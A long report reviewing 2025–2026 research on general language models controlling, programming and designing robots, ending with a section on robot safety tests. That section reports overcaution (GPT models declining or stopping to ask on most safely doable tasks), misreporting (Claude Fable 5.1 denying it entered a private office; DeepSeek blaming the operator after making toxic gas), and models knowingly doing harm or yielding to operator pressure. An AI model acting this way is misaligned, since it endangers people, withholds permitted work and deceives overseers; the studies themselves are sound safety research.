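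The harness that connects a model to a robot can matter as much as the model. Opus 5.5 completed 84.7% of a set of 30 simulated tasks with Bagherieh and colleagues' harness, which let it plan a whole path for the gripper and run its own code. It completed 25.3% of the same tasks with Astranomy, an Nvidia harness that asked for one small movement at a time and didn't allow code. A low score may therefore reflect a poor harness rather than a limit on what the model can do.

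Practice also improves results. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms, Opus 5.5 succeeded 26.4% of the time on its first attempts. Bagherieh and colleagues then let it practise each task up to 48 times and keep notes and useful code. Its success rate on new arrangements of the same tasks rose to 84.1%, above the 68.9% of the best system on the leaderboard. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of five practice runs. In a stricter version, Opus attempted each task once and kept only general lessons, and its success rate still rose to 57.6%. A November test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gives each model five practice attempts per task with a simulated humanoid, then tests it on ten new scenes with only its own notes and code to help.

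These results are relevant to Patel's objection that AI models couldn't learn to operate a robot as people do. Opus learned from a few dozen attempts without any change to the model, though a person would probably need fewer.

### Why general models succeed

Wu and colleagues investigated which of Astra's abilities matters most, using 20 tasks from RoboLab-120. Astra succeeded 43.3% of the time when it chose joint angles with the help of inverse kinematics, but only 20.0% of the time when it had to produce the angles directly. It also did worse when it had to specify every small stage of a movement instead of a target a short way ahead. Sharper images raised its success rate from 71.7% to 83.3%. The researchers conclude that Astra succeeds mainly because it is good at judging where things are, and that ordinary software can do the rest.

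Astra's judgement of position is still rough. In its best setting, it misjudged an object's position by about 9 centimetres on average, or 7 after moving the gripper closer. It can still complete many tasks because it looks again after each move and corrects itself. Its imprecision would also explain why it can drop a block into a bowl but struggles to fit a puzzle piece into its slot, where an error too small to matter in most tasks can keep the piece out.

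General knowledge and reasoning also help. In Bagherieh and colleagues' experiments, when a bottle was four centimetres out of reach, Opus used a wooden spoon to tip it towards itself. When a piece of fruit was too wide to grasp, Opus sometimes pinned it against something heavier and slid the gripper underneath like a forklift. It had no instructions or ready-made routines for either trick. When the researchers then supplied routines for grasping and placing, the six weakest models improved by up to 17.6 percentage points, but the four strongest got worse by up to 7.5. The routines sometimes failed without reporting why, so a strong model couldn't correct the problem itself.

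That result fits the "bitter lesson" in the title of Leet and colleagues' paper. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human expertise.

The source of Astra's spatial ability is less clear. 徐 reports two theories in the industry. One is that OpenAI paid people to produce a lot of 3D training data. The other is that Astra learned about space by writing code for virtual environments and seeing the results. The second would closely resemble the route through games and simulations that Amodei described to Patel. If the first is right, companies may have to pay for more specialised data before models can master touch and force.

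### Precision and touch

Astra's sense of space helps much less when a task needs a precise fit. In the EBench tests, Yao and colleagues found that Astra completed 73.2% of short tasks but only 27.3% of long ones and 11.3% of those that combined high precision with contact. Zhou and colleagues watched it turn a key before the key was properly in the lock, and bring a charger to a socket but fail to plug it in. In their simulated test of tasks that require careful turning and alignment, Astra completed 11.1% of the tasks.

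Some of Astra's failures involved planning more than precision. When the task was to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, Astra followed the order of the instruction and opened the drawer first. The open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl, which its plan hadn't accounted for.

Robot hands with fingers were harder still, and they are the clearest case in which specialist training still gives better results. When Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on a simulated humanoid with such hands, it succeeded 19.0% of the time, while the best trained policy in their comparison had reached 60.5%. A general model can apparently use a two-fingered gripper by deciding where to put it, but with a hand it must also decide what each finger should do.

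The results on touch are more encouraging. On five simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with images alone and 50% when Zhou and colleagues added the measured forces as text. Images from the touch sensors helped less, raising success to 30%. 徐 cites a Tsinghua study in which Astra also received a few demonstrations. Adding touch raised its average success rate from 76.3% to 93.8%, and its success rate at pulling out a key from 30% to 90%. Brooks argued that robots can't learn dexterity without an established way of recording touch. Astra seems able to use touch readings without much training on them, which weakens his argument. It doesn't solve the problem of fingertip sensors wearing out.

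Precision may also be improving quickly. The evaluation company Playground combines the results of many tests into an index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports no measurable progress on precise tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the following three months, the leading model's odds on these tasks rose 21-fold, though from a low level. If the odds are of winning a comparison with another model, a model that had won one comparison in 11 would win about two in three after a rise of that size.

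Robots' Last Exam, a test released on 28 November, has ten scenarios from real workplaces, including making milk tea, brewing coffee and serving as a cashier. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored zero on handling objects. A zero can hide a lot of partial progress, but customers wouldn't pay for unfinished work.

### Speed and cost

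In Bagherieh and colleagues' trials, Opus 5.5 took an average of 182 seconds to put a toy cube and a banana into a bowl, a task a person can do in a few seconds. For 138 of those seconds, the arm stood still while the model was thinking. Across all 12 tasks, Opus 5.5's successful attempts took an average of 280 seconds, compared with 44 for FLUX 3 Action and 62 for π0.5. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra took about 28 minutes on an average RoboDojo task, more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies.

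These delays also limit which tasks are possible. Opus can't change a movement that the arm has already started, so it may be unable to react in time when an object slips. In one of the Harvard tasks, the robot had to press a button to stop a moving cube at the right moment. People succeeded 78% of the time and Astra 54%, even though the simulator, unlike the real world, paused while Astra was thinking. In about half of its failures, Astra brushed the button while getting into position, and in the rest it pressed too late.

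Leet and colleagues measured how speed trades off against cost. The fastest version of Astra completed a step every 1.1 minutes, at $4.51 a step. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 a step but took more than four minutes. Gemini 4 Argon had the best score but was the slowest. Its reasoning sometimes took so long that an arm overheated from holding itself up. The most extreme case 徐 reports comes from tests by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and its partners, in which Astra took over four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder.

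Smaller models could remove much of the delay. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with a small version of the Chinese model Qwen on questions about what a robot should do next. Astra chose the right action 60% of the time and took an average of 8.7 seconds to answer. Qwen was right 36% of the time but answered in 0.28 seconds. With a harness that kept checking the results and let it revise its choices, Qwen succeeded 95% of the time on a real arm, including when people interfered with the task. A fast model that can correct its many small mistakes may therefore suit a robot better than a slow model that makes fewer.

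Large models are also getting faster and cheaper. XDOF found that the average delay before each of Astra's decisions fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 with GPT-6.2. In Leet and colleagues' tests, the lowest cost per step fell to about a sixth in 55 days, and the best score doubled roughly every 54 days between July and October. At 48.4%, the score can double only once more before reaching the maximum. Playground projects that if the pace since September holds, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. That forecast is based on only three months of progress, much of which came from a few major model releases.

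### How researchers and companies reacted

Many roboticists were surprised. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra had "kind of shocked people" but was "not very useful" yet. 徐 describes an informal poll of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a major robotics conference held around the end of September. About a third thought robotics research was over. The largest group took the more practical view that large models were a new tool.

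Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that his laboratory had switched its robot software to Astra and reached about 99% on all its benchmarks overnight. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Astra did better on RoboDojo than any trained policy they compared it with but succeeded only 26.9% of the time, so Fan can't have meant every test in the field.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough. In August he expected general-purpose robots in two to three years, and by October he expected them in one to two. Unitree is best known for its robot bodies, so it stands to gain if another company supplies a good controller. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of a Chinese company that develops specialist robot models, said that language model companies would quite possibly swallow businesses like his, which might have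 only a year or two left. Zhu's prediction is stronger evidence than Wang's because it goes against his own interests.

The doubters mostly accept the test results but question how useful the models are. Jia Peng, a co-founder of another Chinese company, said that Astra understood space well but wouldn't do productive work for another three to five years. Chen Boyuan, who founded a start-up in the field, tried GPT-6 with a robot gripper and found that it could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup. He argues that robots need a foundation model of their own because the physical world changes while a language model is thinking. SenseTime and its partners tested Astra in 12 simulations and on eight kinds of real robot, and concluded that it was basically competent but clearly not yet practical.

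### Is robotics still "a distinct thing"?

The general language models that write software and answer questions can now also control a robot arm through a computer. Playground's index ranks two of them first and second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. In February Amodei called robotics "a distinct thing" from current AI, but for slow work with a simple gripper this is no longer true.

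Amodei's caution is therefore out of date, and what has happened since supports his longer-term prediction. It doesn't yet support the reason he gave for that prediction, because Astra and Opus improved the performance of arms that researchers already owned, and no one had to build a better robot. This fits Binder's view that robots have mostly lacked a competent controller, and it suggests that robot skills could improve alongside general AI instead of a year or two after it. Robotics is still more separate from general AI in tasks that need fingers, quick reactions or a precise fit, and such tasks are common in the skilled trades.

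None of these studies compared a model with people doing the same tasks by hand, which is needed to test Amodei's prediction. In such a comparison, the people would almost certainly have been faster. Most of the tasks also involved moving small objects around a table, which is very different from finding a leak under a floor or helping a patient out of bed.

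## AI that programs and designs robots

Amodei expected capable robots because building them is a skill. Controlling an existing robot arm, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude now do, is only a small part of that skill. Engineers also write a robot's software and design its body. AI can already do much of the programming without help. It has also designed working bodies, though so far mostly for small machines with narrow jobs.

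### Project Fetch

Anthropic has twice tested the use of AI to program robots, both times with the task of getting a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first test, in August 2025. Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers took part, none with much experience of robots. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude.

Each team had one day to work with an off-the-shelf robot. They began by driving it with the manufacturer's controller to learn what it could do. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its video camera and lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser pulses), and write a program to steer it. In the last phase, they had to write software that would make the robot find the ball and bring it back on its own.

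The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, which was difficult because there are several methods and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of that advice and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. Without the hint, the gap would probably have been wider.

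Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it wrote a steering program faster, though that program relied on occasional still pictures, while the one from the team with Claude showed live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. They also told their robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. By the end of the day their robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

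Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. By June 2026 that had changed. In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up to the first report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 with no human teammates. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, and much of it worked the first time.

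Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People steering by hand had managed this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift off course and adjusted the next push. A program written by an Anthropic researcher, who knew more about robots than the volunteers, did fetch the ball, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

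The comparison with people is less impressive than the ratio of 38 to 1 implies. The people were beginners, and someone who had used this robot before would presumably have connected to it much sooner. The staff working without Claude were also missing a tool they normally used every day. Anthropic was testing its own model, in only three trials on one kind of robot. The robot could already walk, so none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as deciding how hard each leg should push.

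But these objections can't explain most of the difference. Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as four people helped by an earlier Claude, and its times varied little between trials. Ilie and colleagues also say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. If so, some of the skill of building robots is a by-product of general progress, as Amodei's argument requires.

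### Training goals written by AI

Somebody had to teach the robot dog to walk in the first place. Engineers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out movements in a simulator and gradually comes to favour the ones that score well. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that an engineer writes. For a robot hand learning to spin a pen, a simple one might be

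reward = *ω* − 5*d* − 0.01*e*

where *ω* is how fast the pen is turning, *d* is 1 if the hand drops it and 0 otherwise, and *e* is the effort of the motors. The difficulty is in choosing the terms and the numbers. If the penalty for dropping the pen is too small, the hand may learn to fling it across the room, since a flung pen spins very fast. If the penalty for effort is too large, the hand may learn to keep still.

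In 2023 a system called Eureka used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, to write reward functions. Eureka gave the model the simulator's code and a task description, and the model wrote several candidates. Eureka trained a policy with each one, then gave the model a written summary of the training results and prompted it for improved versions of the best. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that GPT-4's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

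Later systems extended the method. A policy trained in a simulator can fail on a real robot because of small differences in friction or weight, so engineers train it on a range of values for each. DrEureka had a language model choose the ranges, and the resulting policies worked on a real walking robot without further training. Eurekaverse had a model design increasingly difficult obstacle courses, from which a real robot learned parkour.

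The method has two main weaknesses. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average reward function a model writes fails, so the system has to try many and keep the best. Even if only one in five were good, a batch of 16 would contain at least one good one 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). But each one needs its own training run, which takes a lot of computation, and the system needs a way to recognise success. The second weakness is in long jobs with many steps, for which *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) argues that reward functions written directly by a language model are often inadequate. For example, a single score for "make breakfast" provides little information about which of a robot's thousand movements went wrong.

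An alternative that takes less compute is to skip the training. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model writes the robot's control program, then rewrites it based on observations of one attempt. This method adapts to a new task much faster than Eureka's, but does less well on tasks that benefit from long training.

### Simulations built by AI

Robots can be trained and tested faster in a simulation, but someone has to build it. In September 2026 the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot at work. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the model's uses in robotics, reports that Astra worked out where the cameras had been, reconstructed the scene in three dimensions, estimated physical properties and put everything into MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The resulting simulation could replay the robot's movements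 and calculate what happened when objects touched. The demonstration was posted online without measurements of how closely the simulation matched the original.

Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, provide the measurements that the demonstration lacked, at least for how useful such a simulation can be. Their system, developed at Amazon, lets a coding agent teach itself to use a robot arm:

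1. From a photograph of the workspace and a description of the objects, the agent builds a rough simulation out of ready-made 3D shapes.
2. It invents tasks, writes a test for each that checks whether the robot succeeded, and looks for a kind of task that the robot keeps failing.
3. It rewrites its library of control code to remove that weakness. It also reruns tasks it had already solved, in case the changes have spoiled something, and then looks for the next weakness.
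4. It tries the real robot. After each attempt it adjusts the simulation until the same program goes wrong in the same way, tests several repairs there, and picks one for the next real attempt.

With ten minutes of practice per task on the real robot and no human demonstrations, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates. The best alternative method succeeded in three.

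The result comes from only thirty trials, but it bears on Goldberg's objection that simulation works badly for handling objects. The simulated towel was crude, and a policy trained to make exact movements on it would probably have failed on a real one. The agent learned general procedures and their limits, which still hold when the simulated physics is slightly wrong, and then used the real attempts to correct the simulation where its errors mattered. The approach also cuts the slowest part of the work, practice on the real robot, to ten minutes per task.

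Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulations and training data, whether or not such models ever control robots directly, and thinks this might speed up robotics significantly. Michael noted in August that coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics. Astra and SimEX both appeared in September, so it is too early to tell whether that is still true.

### Why bodies are harder to search for

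A program can be run and corrected in seconds, but a robot body can't do anything until something controls it. To compare two designs fairly, an engineer has to find a good control policy for each. The goal is to find the body *b* with the highest score *S*(*b*, *π_b*), where *π_b* is the best policy for that body. If training a policy takes an hour, comparing 1,000 bodies takes 1,000 hours of computing.

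Reusing an old control policy to test a new robot body is quicker but misleading, because the policy hasn't adapted to that body. A person who woke up with longer legs would stumble at first, even if the new legs were better. An automatic search that judges a body too early can likewise reject a better design. As one remedy, *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes protecting new bodies from competition until their controllers have had time to adapt.

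The number of possible designs is also enormous. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a kit with 132 kinds of part allows about 10⁶⁸ different assemblies of just 25 pieces. No computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them, so every method needs some way to choose which designs to check.

Evolutionary search imitates breeding. It starts with random bodies, keeps those that do best and makes altered copies of them. Karl Sims used it in the 1990s to produce virtual creatures whose bodies and movements evolved together. The method can find shapes that no engineer would have thought of. *Una IA dejó que generaciones de robots compitieran dentro de una simulación* (Parolari, 2026) describes robots from Northwestern University that evolved in simulation, then ran in the real world and kept moving after losing parts of their bodies. But the search gains little information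 from each failure, so it needs a great many attempts.

Gradient-based methods get more information from each attempt. A gradient measures how much the score would change if each dimension of the body changed slightly, so the computer can adjust all the dimensions at once to improve the score. In 2023 David Matthews, Sam Kriegman and colleagues used gradients to design a walking robot within seconds on an ordinary computer. The search started from a body without legs, and the robot walked when the researchers built it. Gradients work best for quantities that vary smoothly, such as the length of a leg. They help less with choosing between two legs and three, or when a small change determines whether a finger touches an object.

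Language models can start from what people already know about machines. In *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and Sun, 2025), a language model proposes a robot's body and reward function together, because a reward that suits a walking robot may be wrong for a hopping one. It then refines the most promising pairs. Fang and colleagues report that the resulting designs significantly outperformed human-engineered ones on eight tasks.

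### Hands and arms

Most of this research has been about how robots move around. In October 2025, *Co-design is powerful and not free* called systematically designing a robot's body and controller together "still nascent" for handling objects. Several groups have since tried it, some of them with robot hands.

*Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the fewest assumptions about what a hand should look like. A design had a central body and up to five limbs of almost any shape, with up to 25 joints. The researchers generated two million bodies and trained a neural network to describe each with a short list of numbers, so that similar bodies had similar lists. An evolutionary search could then move smoothly through the lists, even when a small step added or removed a finger. Every candidate learned its task in simulation, and the researchers 3D-printed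 some of the winning designs.

The best evolved design for rotating objects had two working fingers and a useless stump. In the real world, it rotated unfamiliar objects weighing 16 to 687 grams, averaging about one full turn every 4.5 seconds. The best earlier hand found by automatic search took about 8.5 seconds. The LEAP Hand, a humanlike research hand that people designed, went through the same training but couldn't rotate any of these objects. Another evolved design picked up unfamiliar objects in about eight out of ten attempts.

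A robot hand evolved for five tasks at once, all of which people can do with the same hand, did less well than hands evolved for one task each. In simulation, it could flip cubes, pick things up and hang from a bar nearly as well as the single-task hands, but it rotated objects slowly and dropped the hammer it was supposed to hold.

*Transformer Transformer* (Ha, Liu and Song, 2026) describes a generative model that produces robot designs roughly as an image generator produces pictures. A person records the movement the robot's gripper should make and specifies priorities such as accuracy or low weight. The model then generates a whole robot and predicts how it would move. It could generate and assess 128 candidates in less time than an evolutionary method needed to test five.

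To check the predictions, Ha and colleagues rebuilt ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, to the model's design for flinging a cloth open. The design changed the lengths of the arms and mounted them upside down behind the workspace, which allowed an underarm swing. The gripper's average distance from its intended path fell from 13 to 3.5 centimetres, and the joints didn't have to move as fast. The model clearly improved on a human design for this one movement, but it can only recombine what was in its training data. After training on four-legged robots, for example, it can't produce one with six legs.

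In *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent did the work that a robot hand designer would do at a computer. Its task was to design a hand that could turn an object in either direction without dropping it. The agent wrote the design files, ran a series of tests from least to most resource-intensive, and changed one group of features at a time, depending on which test the design had failed. When improving one ability would have made another worse, it gave a person up to three options to choose from. After 74 candidates, this process produced a four-fingered hand with 16 motors. In simulation, the hand turned a cylinder to the right angle 71% of the time, compared with 52% for the LEAP Hand, and a six-sided prism 46% of the time, compared with 37%.

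Wang and colleagues also tested the design process without the person. The automatic searches produced hands that could catch and hold an object, but none could reliably turn it in one direction, and all could barely turn it in the other. The series of tests helped the agent avoid making a hand worse. After the agent revised an existing hand by itself, the hand could still catch the object in 164 of 165 trials if the agent had used the tests, but in only 14 of 165 if it had not.

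Other projects base the design on the people who will use the hand. *Lang2Morph* (2025) turns a plain-language description of a task into a design for a robot hand. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) shapes the fingers and joints so that the hand can reproduce recorded movements of human fingertips. The second method considers only two fingers and mostly ignores the forces between hand and object. Engineering problems also make turning its designs into working prototypes slow and unreliable.

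### Machines from a box of parts

*RoboBuilder* comes closest to testing Amodei's claim directly, because general AI models designed whole machines that people then built. Nehme and colleagues at MIT gave four coding agents, two based on Claude and two on GPT models, a stock of toy-like bricks, gears and motors. The agents had to design machines that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. They could test a limited number of designs in simulation. If they failed, they could design and add a new part for the researchers to 3D-print.

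In simulation, the agents solved 98% of the easiest tasks, 70% of the middle ones and 48% of the hardest. Conventional search methods with the same number of attempts solved none, because they kept producing wheeled and tracked vehicles. The agents came up with cable cars, walkers and wheels with legs for spokes. They seem to have relied mainly on engineering knowledge they already had. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four, succeeded with its first idea in 57% of its runs, and agents that tried more ideas didn't do better. But they also needed to test their designs, since models that had to submit one without using the simulator solved almost nothing.

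Before the main experiment, the researchers built 15 designs that had passed in a simulator based on published data about the parts. None crossed its real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted away from each other. Opus 5.5 then asked for measurements and used them, with videos of the failures, to correct the simulator. One kind of pin, for instance, resisted less than a fifth as much twisting force as it had in the simulator.

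Of the designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66% also worked when the researchers built them. At the hardest level only 42% did, so roughly one task in five produced a physical machine that crossed the obstacle (0.48 × 0.42). At the two easier levels, the agents watched videos of the machines that had failed and redesigned them, which raised the share that worked from 73% to 93%. In one case, Opus 5.5 saw its machine's wheels spinning against a ridge, concluded that the plastic was more slippery than in the simulator, and switched to a different kind of wheel and gearing.

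Combining abilities was the hardest part, as it was for Guo and colleagues' hands. The agents also had to design a single machine for all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and none of these machines crossed more than six of the real obstacles. The obstacles required different designs, such as a light body that could hang from the rope and a long reach for the wall. All the machines followed a fixed timetable of motor commands and had no sensors, so they couldn't react if anything went wrong. A useful robot would have to combine many more abilities and respond to its surroundings.

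### Better than which human design?

| Project | What AI designed | Where the comparison took place | Result against a human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Hands of free shape | Real world | Better than the LEAP Hand at rotating unfamiliar objects |
| Ha and colleagues | Proportions and layout of a two-armed robot | Real world | Better than the original ALOHA at flinging cloth |
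| Wang and colleagues | A four-fingered hand, with human decisions | Simulation | Better than the LEAP Hand at turning objects |
| Nehme and colleagues | Small machines that cross obstacles | Real world | No human designers took part |

The human designs in the table were at a disadvantage because the LEAP Hand and ALOHA are general-purpose research tools, while the AI systems could tailor their designs to the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand had been revised 74 times for the task and the LEAP Hand not at all. A fairer comparison would give experienced engineers the same task, parts and time as the AI, and *RoboBuilder* would be well suited to it. The results show that AI can adapt a robot's body to a particular job, which is useful in a factory. They are weaker evidence that AI can design a hand good enough for all the jobs a plumber does.

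The AI systems also had the hardest components ready-made. Guo and colleagues' hands and the rebuilt ALOHA used motors that anyone can buy, and the agents in *RoboBuilder* chose theirs from a box. Astra's 3D model of a car transmission doesn't show that the gears would survive 100,000 kilometres. None of these projects compared how long a hand lasts, although poor durability is one of the main problems with existing robot hands. So they don't show whether AI could design a better motor, a tougher fingertip or the precision gears that limit how many humanoids the world can make.

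A designer who had to manufacture a machine would make it easy to assemble, but nothing in *RoboBuilder* rewarded this, and the agents ignored it. A typical successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest design that did the same job, and took about 80 minutes to assemble. In about 20 places, a part already in position blocked the next one.

Anthropic is cautious about hardware too. In its first report on the robot dog, it distinguished controlling existing hardware from designing or improving new hardware. In June, Ilie and colleagues wrote that "more research is needed" on whether models can write control policies for particular tasks or design robotic systems, and that there may be substantial barriers. They added that it would be unwise to rule out rapid progress, since models building their own software tools had seemed outlandish not long before. *SimEX* and *RoboBuilder*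 appeared within the next five months and partly answered these questions, for a table-top arm and for machines made of bricks.

Amodei's remark that AI might make "us" better at building robots fits how Wang and colleagues worked, with a person making the decisions that the tests couldn't settle. In *RoboBuilder* the roles were nearly reversed. The AI did the engineering, while people spent an estimated 240 hours assembling 135 machines, repairing them and setting them on the course.

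## How safely AI models act when they control a robot

A robot that never drops anything can still hurt people by doing what it is told, for example if it puts a bottle of pills within a toddler's reach. Much of the work in Amodei's prediction takes place near people, and a robot that handles objects well but misjudges danger would not be better than a person at that work.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. Most would probably be harmless fumbles. Whether the rest are serious depends partly on how well the robot's controller recognises danger, which researchers have recently begun to test in general AI models.

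### The same situations in text and with a robot

In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues reported tests of the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the situations were written hypotheticals, but they behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

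Bhamidipaty and colleagues say this happens because the models often fail to understand their surroundings. That could explain the knife incident, but it only partly explains the office incident, since Fable at least suspected where it had been. False reports are a separate danger because, if a resident fell while alone with a robot, the care home's manager might have only the robot's account of what happened.

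Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, but companies may well prefer small models for robots because of their speed.

### Orders that a robot should refuse

The evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test using real two-armed robots and five hazardous tasks, in September 2026. One was openly violent, though its target was a doll. The other four sounded like ordinary chores and were dangerous only because of the objects involved.

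*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that two general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct2 were each given every task 20 times. The models explicitly refused on safety grounds in 22 of the 300 trials. Fable refused the violent task all 20 times but refused none of the other four tasks. Astra refused twice and completed 60 of its 100 trials. The figure in the headline of *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is Astra's rate of attempts. Fable's was 80%.

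MolmoAct2 completed only six trials, but it couldn't refuse in words and often couldn't do the task. A robot hasn't shown any judgement if it reaches for the wrong thing and fumbles, and a more skilful version would do more damage.

In October, a larger study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), tested seven general models on the same five tasks in several forms. When a user named the objects and asked for written instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When they had to use camera images to choose positions for a simulated gripper, they refused 19% of the time. Six of them then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 trials. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the real robot.

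Failure to recognise the objects doesn't seem to explain the models' behaviour. When Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of what was on the table, the refusal rate in simulation stayed at 18%. In one chore, the models obeyed in 174 runs on the real robot and never mentioned the hazard, though the same models bring it up when someone asks about it in writing.

The violent task shows that text tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Both Claude models complied with every written request for it, but on the robot, four of the six models, including both Claudes, refused about nine times in ten. The results for this task are not very stable, however. In September, Astra had completed it in 17 of 20 trials. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that Astra refused it most of the time in a separate set of tests. The instruction and the type of robot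 were the same, so some other detail of the set-up may have changed Astra's behaviour, and a buyer would have reason to distrust any single safety score.

### Seeing a danger and acting on it

RoboHarm has only five tasks. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 91 hazardous household scenes built in simulation, based on safety standards and on surveys of home insurance. In one scene, a user asks the robot to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. Astra judged the action risky when asked about it. But when it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

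Such gaps were common among the twelve general models in the study. The table shows five of them. In the remaining trials, the model failed at the task or gave up for some other reason.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
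| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Qwen did the least harm because it was too clumsy to complete most of the tasks. The same was true of the specialist models. When Chang and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on demonstrations that contained no hazards, it became better at harmless tasks, but its rate of harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. Better handling alone would therefore make robots more dangerous in homes, so for Amodei's prediction to come true, their judgement must improve along with their dexterity.

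Researchers disagree about why the models fail. In about half of the harmful trials in Chang and colleagues' study, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. But in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), models pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that mixing two liquids would give off a toxic gas, poured one into the other, and then told the operator that the instructions had asked for that.

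The two studies differed in how easy the hazard was to find. Alt's eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks always included a clue, often on a label or in the laboratory's records, while many of the hazards in Chang and colleagues' scenes were visible only in the picture. Models seem to have trouble both detecting dangers and changing their actions in response. Better image interpretation may reduce the first problem without reducing the second. Fable 5.2 rarely overlooked a hazard in these scenes, and in two thirds of the cases where it did harm, it had detected a danger and gone ahead anyway. For example, it put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to bump the baby.

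Alt's results are more favourable to the leading American models than those of the other studies. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm, but the whole increase came from three models that anyone can download. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting. Alt suggests that their safety training may cover more than conversation. The models in this study also chose from ready-made commands such as "pick" and "pour", whereas the models in Sun and colleagues' study had to work out where to put the gripper, which may have left them less capacity for anything else.

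The safest models in Alt's tests often failed to do tasks that could be done safely. Astra left 28% of harmless tasks undone when it controlled the simulated arm, in some cases because the arm itself failed. When there was a safe way to do a hazardous task, the GPT models declined or stopped to ask 84% of the time. A care assistant who did this would be safe but tiring to work with. Fable 5.2 was more useful but easier to persuade. It obeyed the original order in only 2 of 220 episodes with the robot, but gave way in 54 more when the operator insisted. Most models that gave way did so after a simple reassurance that gave no sign that the operator understood the hazard.

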